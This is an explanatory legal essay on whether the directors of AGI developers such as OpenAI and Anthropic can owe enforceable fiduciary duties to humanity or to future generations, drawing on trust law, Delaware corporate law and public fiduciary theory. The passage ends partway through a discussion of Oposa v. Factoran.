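# Fiduciary duties to humanity or to member states: what the directors of an AGI developer can be made to answer for

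## What a fiduciary duty is, and what AGI developers have promised

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a short statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter in 2018. It says, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to use entrusted power loyally and carefully for another person or for a set purpose, not for oneself. Trustees, lawyers and company directors owe such duties. OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2018, and its mission, then as now, was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

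A lawyer would need to know more before concluding that this sentence creates a duty. "Our" might refer to the corporation, its directors or everyone who works there. The difference matters because directors owe fiduciary duties when they run a corporation, but the corporation itself does not ordinarily owe them to outsiders. "Primary" implies lesser duties, which OpenAI does not list. The sentence also does not specify who could complain of a breach or which court would hear the complaint. OpenAI adds that it expects to need substantial resources and "will always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest" among employees and stakeholders. Conflicts of interest are the central concern of fiduciary law, so OpenAI probably meant "fiduciary" in its legal sense, but that does not settle whether it created a legal duty.

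### The parts of a fiduciary duty

A family trust is a simple example of a fiduciary relationship. Suppose a man leaves $50,000 for his eight-year-old granddaughter and appoints his brother to hold the money until she turns 18. The brother, as trustee, is a fiduciary who must act in the interests of the girl, the beneficiary. His duty of loyalty forbids him to lend the money to his own restaurant, even at a good rate of interest. His duty of care requires him to look after the money as a sensible investor would. He breaches that duty if he puts it all into a stranger's start-up without reading the accounts, even though he gains nothing by it.

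Standing is the right to bring a particular claim before a court. In an ordinary trust it belongs mainly to the beneficiaries, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. If the brother spends the money, the girl can sue, through an adult who acts for her while she is a child. Her schoolteacher has no standing, even if the theft is obvious. A court that finds for the girl can order the brother to repay the loss personally, make him give up any profit and remove him as trustee. But a duty can exist when nobody is in a position to enforce it. If no adult is willing to act for the girl, the brother still owes her the same duty, but he may get away with breaking it for ten years.

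*Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case of 1928, is the famous example of how demanding a duty of loyalty can be. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) compares the case with OpenAI's Charter. Meinhard and Salmon had a joint venture to lease and develop a property. As the lease ran out, the landlord offered Salmon a new and more valuable deal, and Salmon took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that he had broken his fiduciary duty, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo described the standard as "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". Latsonas finds it hard to see how a duty as broad as one to humanity could bind anybody in this way. That seems right if the Charter's sentence is read alone. The court could decide against Salmon because it could identify the partner who lost out, the opportunity he lost and the disclosure Salmon should have made.

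### What directors should do, and how closely a court looks

Directors also owe loyalty and care, but corporate law distinguishes between a standard of conduct and a standard of review. Under the standard of conduct, directors should inform themselves, act in good faith, and put the corporation's interests before their own. The standard of review is the test a judge applies if somebody sues. The two standards can differ widely for directors. They differ much less for a trustee, because the judge asks more or less directly whether he behaved as a prudent person would.

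In Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic incorporated, judges start from the business judgment rule. They presume that directors informed themselves, had honest motives and really thought the decision was good for the corporation, and the person suing has to rebut this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls the rule a bedrock doctrine under which courts do not second-guess decisions that directors made with care and without conflicts of interest. The standard of care is lenient, since a claimant generally has to show gross negligence. Delaware also lets a corporation's certificate of incorporation free its directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty.

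If the directors of an AI developer skim a safety report, ask two questions and approve the release of a new model, they may fall short of what conscientious directors should do and still win in court. But if they stood to gain personally from the release, they could lose the protection of the business judgment presumption, and a judge might require them to prove that the transaction was fair to the corporation in both price and process.

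Defenders of the rule usually argue that judges know little about business and see every decision with hindsight, and that directors who feared liability for honest mistakes would stop taking sensible risks. At a company with a public mission, the rule protects directors who give up revenue to delay a risky product, but it gives much the same protection to directors who decide, without any personal conflict, to put off pursuing the mission.

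### Certificates, charters, contracts and press statements

The legal force of a promise also depends on which document contains it. A corporation's founding document is its certificate of incorporation, which it files with the state. Directors must obey the certificate, and changing it takes a formal procedure and a new filing. American lawyers often call this document the "charter", so it is easily confused with the OpenAI Charter.

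OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and included it in a registration with California's charity regulator (OpenAI, 2017). The certificate stated the corporation's purpose as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public", and ruled out "the private gain of any person". The purpose clause did not contain the words "fiduciary" or "humanity", but OpenAI later amended it. In *An Open Letter* to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, opponents of the company's plan to restructure quoted a purpose clause about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They argued that ending the nonprofit's control would be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers that the certificate grants, an argument that the Charter alone could not support.

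The Charter is a web page, and its sentence about humanity is not legally binding by itself. Corporate boards often make emphatic declarations of social responsibility, the corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita wrote in 2024, but no mechanism exists for holding them to these promises. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 stock market listing, and those words were not legally binding either, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). A company can also write a new page. On 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive set out five principles that repeat the mission but leave out the fiduciary sentence (Altman, *Our principles*, 2026). The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June, so the company had neither withdrawn the sentence nor restated it.

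Contracts can give such a text some of the force it lacks. When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that the new entity's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims. Every investor and employee agreed in writing that the Charter came first, even at the cost of their own financial stake. An investor who has signed that can hardly sue because the directors put safety ahead of returns. But ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and the public is not a party to these agreements.

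In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI later agreed that its reorganised business, a public benefit corporation (PBC), would publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". This falls some way short of a promise to obey every line of the Charter. Another clause comes closer to the Charter's statement that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It says that the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries", and leaves the content of those duties to Delaware law.

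Tallarita doubted that the "founding agreement" on which Elon Musk, an early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024 was a contract at all. Tallarita thought a donor could write a better one that banned specific transactions, such as selling assets to for-profit firms. But no contract can settle in advance whom to appoint as chief executive, when to dismiss that person, or how to weigh business against social needs in a given week. The board has to keep discretion over those decisions, and the mission depends mostly on them. Musk also argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which is property held for a purpose the law treats as charitable. The judge thought the case would depend on whether they had, Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not reach the merits, according to Fortune (2026), so the courts have not answered that question.

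Press statements are the least binding. OpenAI's founding announcement promised "value for everyone rather than shareholders", and Altman told an interviewer in 2017 that the organisation wanted to be accountable only to humanity as a whole. A court might treat such remarks as evidence of what donors thought they were funding. Statements to the tax authorities carry more weight, because a charity's tax exemption depends on its purpose. OpenAI's 2016 application for exemption described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The software developer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's tax filings from 2016 to 2024 and found that the company had reworded them.

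Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares the promises of three leading developers, which sound almost alike but differ greatly in legal footing. Google DeepMind's mission to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" comes from the "About" page of a business inside an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI states its fiduciary duty to humanity in its Charter. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

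A certificate can change too. Willison (2026) found, in copies from the State of Delaware, that Anthropic's first version, from 2021, included the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Lévesque concludes that all three companies ultimately resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. Even if so, they may not have broken any duty, because that depends on how much latitude each legal form gives directors.

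### Four legal forms

A charity in the United States is often a nonprofit corporation, which may not distribute profits to owners. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, that its founders chose this form because they thought a public charity would serve the mission best. A charity's directors owe duties of loyalty and care, as business directors do, but they owe them to the charity's purposes because it has no shareholders. Usually only fellow directors and the state's attorney general can sue to enforce these duties.

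A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's operating business and Anthropic are PBCs, as are a few smaller listed companies such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker. Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what a proper balance requires.

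A purpose trust holds property for a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries who could enforce it. The common law used to reject such trusts unless the purpose was charitable, because no one could take the trustee to court. Most American states now permit them. The person who creates the trust names an enforcer, who has the right to hold the trustees to the purpose. If the creator names no one, the court appoints an enforcer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors, is a purpose trust.

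States create a treaty organisation by signing an agreement that sets its purposes and governing bodies. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, delegates of the member states sit on the governing council. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is a treaty organisation. The people who run one may serve the states that pay for it, a wider public mentioned in the treaty, or both. National courts usually cannot hear claims against the organisation, because its member states have granted it immunity.

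### OpenAI and Anthropic in brief

OpenAI has gone through two large reorganisations, which OpenAI's *Our structure* dates to 2019 and 2025.

- 2015: Altman, Musk and others found OpenAI as a Delaware nonprofit.
- 2018: OpenAI publishes the Charter.
- 2019: The nonprofit creates a for-profit arm under its own control and caps investors' returns.
- 2023: The board dismisses Altman in November and takes him back within days.
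- 2025: The for-profit arm becomes a PBC in October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of it and appoints all its directors.

Anthropic's history is shorter.

- 2021: Anthropic incorporates in Delaware and commits itself to a public benefit in its certificate.
- 2026: Its shares begin trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, as Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported.

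OpenAI's promise came closest to a practical test in 2023, when directors dismissed Altman. One of them later explained that the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", and that the mission came first. After the dismissal, large numbers of employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and most of those directors lost their seats. Tallarita attributes the reversal to pressure from investors, while *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives as much weight to staff who held a stake in future profits. No judge decided whether anyone had breached a fiduciary duty.

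### Five questions for every form

Five questions help distinguish an enforceable duty from a good intention, whichever legal form a developer chooses. A reader can answer all five for the family trust but very few from the Charter's sentence alone.

| Question | The $50,000 trust | The Charter's sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Whom or what must the fiduciary serve? | The granddaughter | "Humanity", without further definition |
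| How definite is the duty? | Invest prudently and hand over the money when she turns 18 | Use influence over AGI for the benefit of all; avoid harm to humanity and undue concentration of power |
| Who can sue? | The granddaughter, or an adult acting for her | Nobody named |
| How strictly does a court review the decision? | Closely, against what a prudent person would do | No standard given; for directors of a Delaware corporation, judges start from the business judgment rule |
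| What can the court order? | Repayment, surrender of profits, removal of the trustee | No remedy given |

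## Can humanity be the beneficiary of a fiduciary duty?

In the Charter, OpenAI put humanity in the place of the beneficiary. Someone who takes the wording literally could argue as follows:

1. The directors of an AGI developer hold discretionary power over the vital interests of everyone alive, such as their safety and their livelihoods.
2. People who undertake to use such power for others owe those others fiduciary duties.
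3. OpenAI's directors have undertaken, through the Charter, to use their power for everyone.
4. So OpenAI's directors owe fiduciary duties to everyone.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true and "power" means the same thing in all of them. It probably doesn't.

### What kind of power

*Fiduciary Governance* (Miller and Gold, 2015) sets out three features that Evan Fox-Decent, a legal theorist at McGill University, looks for in a fiduciary relationship. The fiduciary has some discretion or power, can use it unilaterally in ways that affect the other party's legal or practical interests, and has the other party peculiarly at their mercy. A fisherman in Ghana who has never used a chatbot may die if a developer releases a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon, and he has no way to opt out, vote on the release or inspect the safety tests. By Fox-Decent's criteria, he looks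 like a beneficiary.

Miller and Gold have a narrower idea of power, in which a fiduciary exercises legal powers that derive from somebody else's authority. An agent can sign a contract that binds her principal, and a trustee can sell the trust's shares. Many people have only factual power over others. The owner of a chemical plant can poison the town downriver, and the law deals with that through permits, inspections and damages for negligence, without requiring the owner to run the plant loyally for the town's benefit. OpenAI's directors have legal powers over OpenAI's money, staff and models, but they cannot sell the fisherman's boat or consent to surgery on his behalf.

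So the first premise is true of factual power, but fiduciary duties mostly attach to legal power. One could fairly argue that the law should change, because this distinction did little harm when the people with factual power ran chemical plants but may do a lot when they build systems that outperform humans at most work. But a legislature that accepted this argument could license and inspect AI developers, as it does the operators of nuclear reactors, without making anyone a fiduciary.

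### Is a public statement an undertaking?

Some fiduciary duties arise without a promise from the fiduciary or consent from the beneficiary. Children do not choose their parents, and hardly anyone has agreed to be governed. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009) argue in *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights* that a state owes duties to the citizens and noncitizens under its power because it has assumed "irresistible sovereign powers". If power alone were enough to create a fiduciary duty, whether an AGI developer owed one to humanity would hardly depend on its Charter.

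This reasoning is difficult to extend to a company. The law gives parents their authority, and according to Criddle and Fox-Decent, international law entrusts authority to states by recognising them, but no law has entrusted AGI to OpenAI. Even the case of parents is not fully settled, since *The Private Law State* (Davis 2018) cites American courts that have denied that parenthood by itself creates a fiduciary relationship.

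The argument therefore depends on OpenAI's promise. Humanity never accepted it, but that doesn't defeat the argument, since the eight-year-old granddaughter never agreed to her trust either. In such cases, Miller and Gold explain, a benefactor creates the relationship and gives the fiduciary its authority. The grandfather owned the $50,000 that he put under his brother's control, but nobody owned humanity's future and handed control of it to OpenAI in 2018. OpenAI's directors did receive a corporate form from the state of Delaware and money from donors, both for the purpose in the certificate of incorporation.

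English judges often follow *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996) in defining a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another "in a particular matter", in circumstances that give rise to trust and confidence. The Charter does identify a matter, the use of whatever influence OpenAI gains over the deployment of AGI, but trust and confidence are harder to find. A donor who read the Charter and then gave $1 million might be able to show some, but the fisherman has not read it. A court would more likely treat the sentence as a statement of aims than as an undertaking to eight billion people, though it may still bind OpenAI morally, as public promises do.

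### The rule in *Morice v Bishop of Durham*

OpenAI could have left less room for doubt by formally declaring a private trust with humanity as its beneficiary. That trust would have faced a rule associated with *Morice v Bishop of Durham*, an English case decided in 1804 and upheld by Lord Eldon on appeal in 1805. Ann Cracherode had left the remainder of her estate to the bishop, to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of, and her next of kin challenged the gift. The bishop wanted nothing for himself and was willing to carry out her wishes, but Sir William Grant ruled against him. Grant held that the trust was not charitable, because benevolence and liberality were wider than charity, and that any other trust needs somebody "in whose favour the Court can decree performance". There was nobody, so the relatives took the money.

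The judges worried that a court could not control how the bishop spent the money. If he had spent it on his own palace, no individual could have gone to court to claim it. A judge would not have known what to order instead, because a gift to a poor cousin, a picture gallery or a regiment might each have counted as liberal. Miller and Gold make a similar point about divorce lawyers, who cannot do their job until the client tells them what he wants done about the house and the children. They write that such a mandate would usually be "hopelessly vague" without a particular person's interests to serve.

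American law has the same rule. The Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted, requires a private trust to have an ascertainable beneficiary. According to the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of the law, a transfer in trust for "the members of an indefinite class of persons" creates no trust.

Humanity is an unusual kind of indefinite class. Its members are easier to identify than "my good friends", but its size is a problem. In the 1980s an English court refused to uphold a county council's trust for the roughly 2.5 million inhabitants of West Yorkshire because it was unworkable. Shared among eight billion people, the grandfather's $50,000 would come to less than a thousandth of a cent each. Everyone would have standing to sue, but almost no one would have a reason to do so. If two people asked for opposite orders, the word "humanity" would not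 help the judge choose between them.

However, the rule applies only to private trusts, and charity law makes an exception for charitable purposes. Corporate directors also do not need a trust to be fiduciaries. A judge who would refuse to enforce a private trust for humanity could still hold directors to a corporation's purpose of benefiting humanity.

### States as trustees of humanity

Legal scholars have extended fiduciary ideas well beyond trusts. A post on the law blog Balkinization (2020) calls this "fiduciary creep" and quotes James Grimmelmann's remark that scholars now argue for treating legislators, judges, jurors and even friends as fiduciaries.

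Evan Criddle and Fox-Decent went furthest towards the Charter's wording in their book *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016). They argue that a state owes fiduciary duties first to its own people and second to humanity, so it may not, for example, gratuitously kill enemy soldiers or turn refugees away without a compelling reason. Their test of legitimacy, which they restate in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* (2016), is whether one can interpret the state's actions as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power. They point out that international law already uses trusteeship in some places. It treats an occupying army as a trustee for the people who live in the territory, and the international administrations of East Timor and Kosovo worked on similar principles.

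Private fiduciaries can also have two-level duties of this kind. Davis gives the examples of lawyers, who must promote the fair administration of justice, and doctors, who must protect public health. A lawyer must not deceive the court to help her client, but she still works for the client. A company could copy this arrangement by putting loyalty to the corporation first and limiting it with a duty to the public. OpenAI's Charter reverses the order by making the duty to humanity "primary".

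Eyal Benvenisti, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, asks rather less of states. Benvenisti (2011), in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, argued that governments should consider foreigners' interests when their policies have effects abroad, even if no treaty requires it. A later version, Benvenisti's 2013 article of the same name, compares the old idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate separated from its neighbours by rivers or deserts, and modern sovereignty to owning a small apartment in a crowded high-rise. The apartment owner can live mainly for her own sake, but she should talk to the neighbours before she knocks down a wall. According to Opinio Juris' *AJIL Symposium* (2013), the theory gives foreigners a voice but does not authorise any state to intervene in another.

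In 2025 the International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in a passage about fairness between generations in its advisory opinion on climate change. Benvenisti (2026), in *Trustees of Humanity*, reads the opinion as supporting the theory in several important respects. But a commentary on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog explains that the judges used the principle as a guide to interpreting other rules and did not think it created obligations of its own. So even the highest court for disputes between states has not turned the phrase into a duty that anyone could sue on.

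Trusteeship also has an ugly history. Davis writes that colonial governments claimed authority over Indigenous lands as trustees with a mandate to bring civilisation, and denied Indigenous property rights on that basis. According to a Tel Aviv University text on the theory, most scholars then unsurprisingly abandoned the idea for decades. This history bears on OpenAI because a fiduciary gains authority as well as duties. A trustee may override the beneficiary's wishes for what he believes is her good. Directors who call themselves humanity's fiduciaries claim to judge what is good for humanity, which cannot vote them out. Benvenisti would give the affected outsiders a hearing, but the Charter contains no procedure for one.

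### Duties to a purpose

Miller and Gold's account would allow directors to owe a fiduciary duty without having eight billion beneficiaries. Most fiduciaries, they say, have a "service mandate": they look after the interests of a particular person, as a lawyer does for a client. Others have a "governance mandate" to pursue an abstract purpose. The trustees of a charitable trust are the clearest example. One such trust founded the King's School in Canterbury, and it has continued for well over a thousand years as its trustees and pupils have changed.

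They redefine a fiduciary as someone with discretionary power to pursue either another person's significant practical interests or "an abstract other-regarding purpose". Much of the ordinary duty of loyalty carries over to purposes. The fiduciary must use the power only to advance the purpose, must avoid personal interests that might interfere, and must not take on a second job that could conflict with the first. Other parts of the duty do not carry over, because a purpose has no "best interests" and nobody can treat it unfairly.

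Ethan Leib, David Ponet and Michael Serota think we must identify a fiduciary's beneficiary before we can work out what she owes. Their example is Jane, a New Jersey state legislator, who might be a fiduciary for her constituents, all the state's citizens, the whole nation or people not yet born. Miller and Gold disagree. If Jane may legitimately pursue environmental protection, they argue, she can be loyal to that purpose without anyone ranking the people who stand to gain from it. They admit that this largely shifts the difficulty, since somebody still has to establish which purposes Jane should serve and who gets to set them.

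Applied to OpenAI, their theory suggests that directors can owe a duty to the purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, even though no human being has a personal right to its performance. This seems the most defensible reading of the Charter's sentence. It does not require humanity's consent, a list of beneficiaries or a grant of authority from the fisherman, though it also gives him no claim. Miller and Gold call such duties "standalone", because the fiduciary owes them to nobody in particular and has to answer to a monitor, such as a regulator or a fellow trustee. The purpose must also be "tolerably clear", but people who agree that AGI should benefit humanity may agree on little else about that purpose.

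### Too many masters

Corporate lawyers argued over a smaller version of this problem in the 1930s. Adolf Berle of Columbia wrote in 1931 that managers hold all their powers for the benefit of the shareholders. E. Merrick Dodd of Harvard replied in 1932 that a business has a social function as well as a profit-making one, so its managers may also act for workers, customers and the public. Berle answered that it was unwise to loosen the duty to shareholders until somebody produced a clear and enforceable scheme of responsibilities to those other groups, because managers would end up answering to no one.

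Humanity is the extreme case, since almost any decision helps somebody among eight billion people. Directors can defend releasing a model early by citing the patients it may cure, or holding it back by citing the people an accident might kill.

Trust lawyers have a partial answer to Berle, because trustees often serve people who want opposite things. Suppose a man leaves money in trust, with the income going to his widow for life and the capital to his children when she dies. She would prefer bonds that pay a high income now, while the children would prefer shares that grow for 20 years without paying dividends. The trustee's duty of impartiality requires him to give due regard to both sides, but not to treat them identically. The children can sue him if he buys only high-income bonds because the widow is an old friend. But they would probably lose if he considered everyone's needs and then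 chose 60% shares and 40% bonds, or a 50–50 split. Fox-Decent relies on this part of the law when he argues that loyalty turns into fairness and reasonableness once beneficiaries' interests conflict.

So a fiduciary can owe a duty to people whose interests conflict. But the will specified who gets the income and who gets the capital, so a judge can measure the trustee's conduct against it. No document allocates the benefits and risks of AGI among humanity. The duty of loyalty also weakens as the beneficiaries multiply and their interests diverge, until it amounts to what Davis calls "due regard".

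Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different difficulty in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), a response to Jack Balkin's proposal that the law treat companies such as Facebook as fiduciaries for the users whose data they hold. Khan and Pozen objected that the directors of a Delaware company already owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. They argued that if the company makes its money by keeping users online and selling advertisers access to them, it cannot also be loyal to those users.

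The duty of impartiality does little to help here because it governs how a trustee treats several beneficiaries of the same trust, whereas Khan and Pozen describe a company with two separate sets of obligations. Balkin replied that a duty to users would limit how directors may pursue profit, as other laws already do. This argument works if a legislature creates the duty, but not if the company merely announces one on its website, as OpenAI did in the Charter.

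Davis doubts that borrowing from private law can settle questions like these. Its detailed rules fit public life badly, and the general idea of a fiduciary is too vague to decide anything. A believer in exclusive loyalty can cite fiduciary law as easily as Criddle and Fox-Decent can, because most lawyers agree that company directors owe fiduciary duties to shareholders and not to everyone the company affects. Davis's earlier paper, *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014), examined American attempts to treat officials as fiduciaries. It argued that even the few fairly narrow rules lawmakers had imposed against corruption and self-dealing suggested problems in practice, which became acute when federal courts tried broader duties. Politicians serve no discrete class of people and have no single thing to maximise.

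An AI developer's directors have an easier job than a government in one respect, because they can adopt a single purpose. Davis still thinks fiduciary reasoning can give lawyers a disciplined way to argue about power, even where it cannot settle the question.

### One release decision

Suppose a court accepted that directors owe a duty to humanity. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much that would decide. A developer has built a model that is very good at medical research. If the board releases it to everyone now, it will save 2 million people alive today over the next year. Release also adds a small chance of a catastrophe that would kill 1 billion. One team of testers puts that chance at 1 in 5,000 and another at 1 in 200. The board could instead give the model only to 40 research hospitals, which would save 1.5 million people and cut the added risk to a quarter of that level.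 Or it could wait a year for more safety work, which would remove the added risk but save none of the 2 million.

Multiplying the billion deaths by their probability gives the expected number of deaths. The table subtracts that from the number of lives saved.

| Choice | If the risk of full release is 1 in 5,000 | If the risk of full release is 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 1.8 million saved | 3 million lost |
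| Hospitals only | 1.45 million saved | 250,000 saved |
| Wait a year | 0 | 0 |

The duty would rule out self-dealing. Suppose the chair of the board will receive $40 million in shares if the model ships before the end of December, and she votes for full release. On trust principles she has broken the rule against conflicts of interest, even if full release was the best choice and she sincerely thought so. Criddle and Fox-Decent stress that motive is irrelevant to this rule, citing an 1896 English case in which the judges accepted that a fiduciary can break it "with perfect good faith". An ordinary beneficiary could consent to the conflict, but humanity can't, so the chair would have to give up either the shares or the vote.

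Directors would also breach their duty by deciding in ignorance. On Criddle's account, the duty of care requires a fiduciary to clarify the problem, work out the permissible options, weigh the pros and cons of each and develop an objectively reasonable rationale. Directors have not done that if they approve full release after reading only the more optimistic report, or if they never ask about the hospitals, the one choice in the table that comes out ahead on both estimates.

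Suppose nearly all the medical gains go to rich countries, while the catastrophe could kill anyone. Directors who leave the fisherman out of their calculations because he will never be a customer are indifferent to him, which would also breach the duty. Directors might not breach it if they take him into account and still decide to release the model.

In *Fiduciary Political Theory*, Leib and Galoob (2016) argue that a fiduciary must also act for the right reasons. A director who votes to wait only because she fears a lawsuit would fail their test. Criddle and Fox-Decent answer that the law does not examine motives as long as the fiduciary acts with due regard for the beneficiaries. The cases on conflicts of interest seem to support their view.

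Once the directors have dealt with their conflicts, read both reports and counted everyone, the duty leaves all three choices open. A director who trusts the optimistic team and adds up expected lives will release the model to everyone. One who cannot tell which team is right may prefer the hospitals. Another may think it worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them, and vote to wait, knowing that 2 million people could die as a result. The figures also leave out future people, who would never be born if the catastrophe were large enough. Trustees usually handle risk by spreading the money over many investments, but the board cannot spread this risk, because everyone faces the same catastrophe.

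Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation already have to avoid self-dealing and gross carelessness. A duty to humanity would mainly add the ban on indifference, requiring them to consider people who will never buy anything from the company. That is a real addition, but directors could meet much of it by carefully recording in a few pages of board minutes that they had considered those people.

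## Future generations as beneficiaries

In OpenAI's Charter, "humanity" could cover people who will be alive in 2150 as well as those alive now. Directors who wanted to serve future people would have to distinguish three groups:

- Living children already have legal rights, and an adult can sue for them. They also have a long future to protect. A girl who is eight in 2026 will turn 82 in 2100.
- Some people who are not yet born will exist whatever the directors decide. A baby due next month is an example.
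- Other people will exist only if the directors decide one way and not the other.

Almost everyone born more than a few years after an important decision probably would not have existed without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that a different egg and sperm would produce a different person, and that if conception were delayed by a split second, a different sperm would probably fertilize the egg. Releasing a powerful AI model would change millions of people's jobs, moods and daily schedules, and so change which children they have. People will be alive in 2150 unless there is a catastrophe, and the directors' decision helps determine who those people are.

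### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew an uncomfortable conclusion from this in the 1980s. In one example, a community can either conserve natural resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for the next two centuries, but after that the quality of life falls a great deal. Take a woman born 300 years later, whose life is hard but still worth living. If the community had conserved the resources, different couples would have met and conceived at different moments, and she would almost certainly never have existed. So the community did not make her worse off, though it seems natural to say that it harmed her, and the same is true of everyone else in her generation. If a choice can be wrong only when it is bad for somebody, the community did nothing wrong, which is hard to believe, and this difficulty is known as the non-identity problem.

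The non-identity problem arises only for people whose existence depends on the decision, who are most of those usually meant by "future generations". Living children and a baby due next month will exist either way, so a reckless decision can leave them worse off in the ordinary sense.

The problem arises in fiduciary law when a court tries to award compensation. A trustee who loses a beneficiary's money normally has to restore what she would have had if he had done his duty. If she would not have existed had he done his duty, there is no such amount. English judges faced a similar difficulty in *McKay v Essex Area Health Authority* (1982). A girl born with disabilities sued because doctors had failed to detect her mother's rubella, which denied her mother the chance to end the pregnancy. The Court of Appeal rejected the girl's claim that the doctors should have prevented her birth, partly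 because no judge could compare her life with not existing and value the difference in money.

But a director can break some fiduciary rules without harming anyone. The chair who votes for release with $40 million in shares at stake breaks the rule against conflicts of interest, and a court could take the shares from her regardless of which people are born afterwards.

Philosophers have proposed several solutions to the non-identity problem. Some think an action can harm or wrong a person without leaving her worse off. Others look for the wrong in the agent's reasons and attitudes, which is close to the idea that a fiduciary must not be indifferent to a beneficiary. Many consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, drop the assumption that every wrong needs a victim and compare whole futures, regardless of who lives in them.

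If directors owe a duty to a purpose, such as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, they can compare humanity's condition in 2150 after each choice without asking whether any particular person would be worse off. They can also count the loss of humanity's future if a catastrophe killed everyone, even though the people who might have lived in 2150 would never exist to be harmed.

Comparing whole futures raises another difficulty. Suppose one choice leads to 10 billion people with excellent lives, and another leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the population is large enough, the crowded future comes out better when everyone's wellbeing is added up. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and a purpose clause about benefiting humanity does not settle whether directors should accept it. That uncertainty would rarely excuse them, though, because a decision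 that risks a catastrophe for little gain is bad whether they care about the number of people or how well each person lives.

### How trusts provide for people who are not yet born

Trust lawyers dealt with unborn beneficiaries long before Parfit. Suppose a grandmother leaves a block of flats in trust for her son Daniel during his life, and then for his children. Daniel has one daughter, Ruth. Any brothers or sisters born later will share the property with her, because the trust describes its beneficiaries without naming them. Managing a block of flats seldom affects which children Daniel has, so the trustees can usually ignore the non-identity problem.

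Now suppose the trustee asks a court to approve a sale of the flats. The unborn children cannot object, so the court can appoint a guardian ad litem, usually a lawyer, to represent them in that one case. Or it can rely on virtual representation, in which a living person stands in for them. The Uniform Trust Code allows this if the two people's interests in the question are substantially identical and do not conflict. Ruth, acting through an adult, could probably represent her future siblings, since they would all want a good price. Daniel might not be able to, because he gains from high rents now, while the children gain from the value of the building later.

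It would be hard to find someone alive today who could represent the people of 2150 as Ruth could represent her siblings. A cancer patient may want a developer to release its medical model immediately. People in 2150 would also suffer from a catastrophe, but they could get the same medicines from a later and safer release. Their interests conflict with the patient's, so under trust principles they would need their own guardian, and directors would have to treat both sides impartially. The guardian would also have a harder job than a lawyer for Ruth's siblings, who can safely assume that the siblings would prefer more money to less.

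Private trusts traditionally could not last long enough to benefit many future generations. The rule against perpetuities required a beneficiary's interest to become certain within 21 years after the death of someone alive when the trust began. In practice this often meant about a century. Judges developed the rule to stop the dead from controlling property indefinitely. England now allows 125 years for new trusts, and several American states, including Delaware, let many private trusts continue for ever.

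Charitable trusts have long been allowed to last forever. The usual justification is that they serve the public rather than one family's descendants, and that a court can adjust a purpose that has become impossible to carry out. A founder who wants directors to serve people in 2150 is therefore better off writing a charitable purpose than naming future generations as beneficiaries of a private trust.

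### Children and the unborn in court

Most lawsuits on behalf of future generations have been about the environment. The plaintiffs have usually included living children, and the defendants have usually been governments.

In 1990, a group of children and their parents sued the Philippine environment secretary to cancel every logging licence in the country. They alleged that the rainforest had shrunk from about 16 million hectares to 1.2 million in roughly 25 years, and claimed to represent "their generation as well as generations yet unborn". A trial judge dismissed the case, but in *Oposa v. Factoran*, Davide (1993) wrote for the Supreme Court that the children could sue for succeeding generations on the basis of "intergenerational responsibility". He reasoned that each generation must preserve nature for the next, so children who assert their own constitutional right to a healthy environment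 are also performing a duty to later generations.

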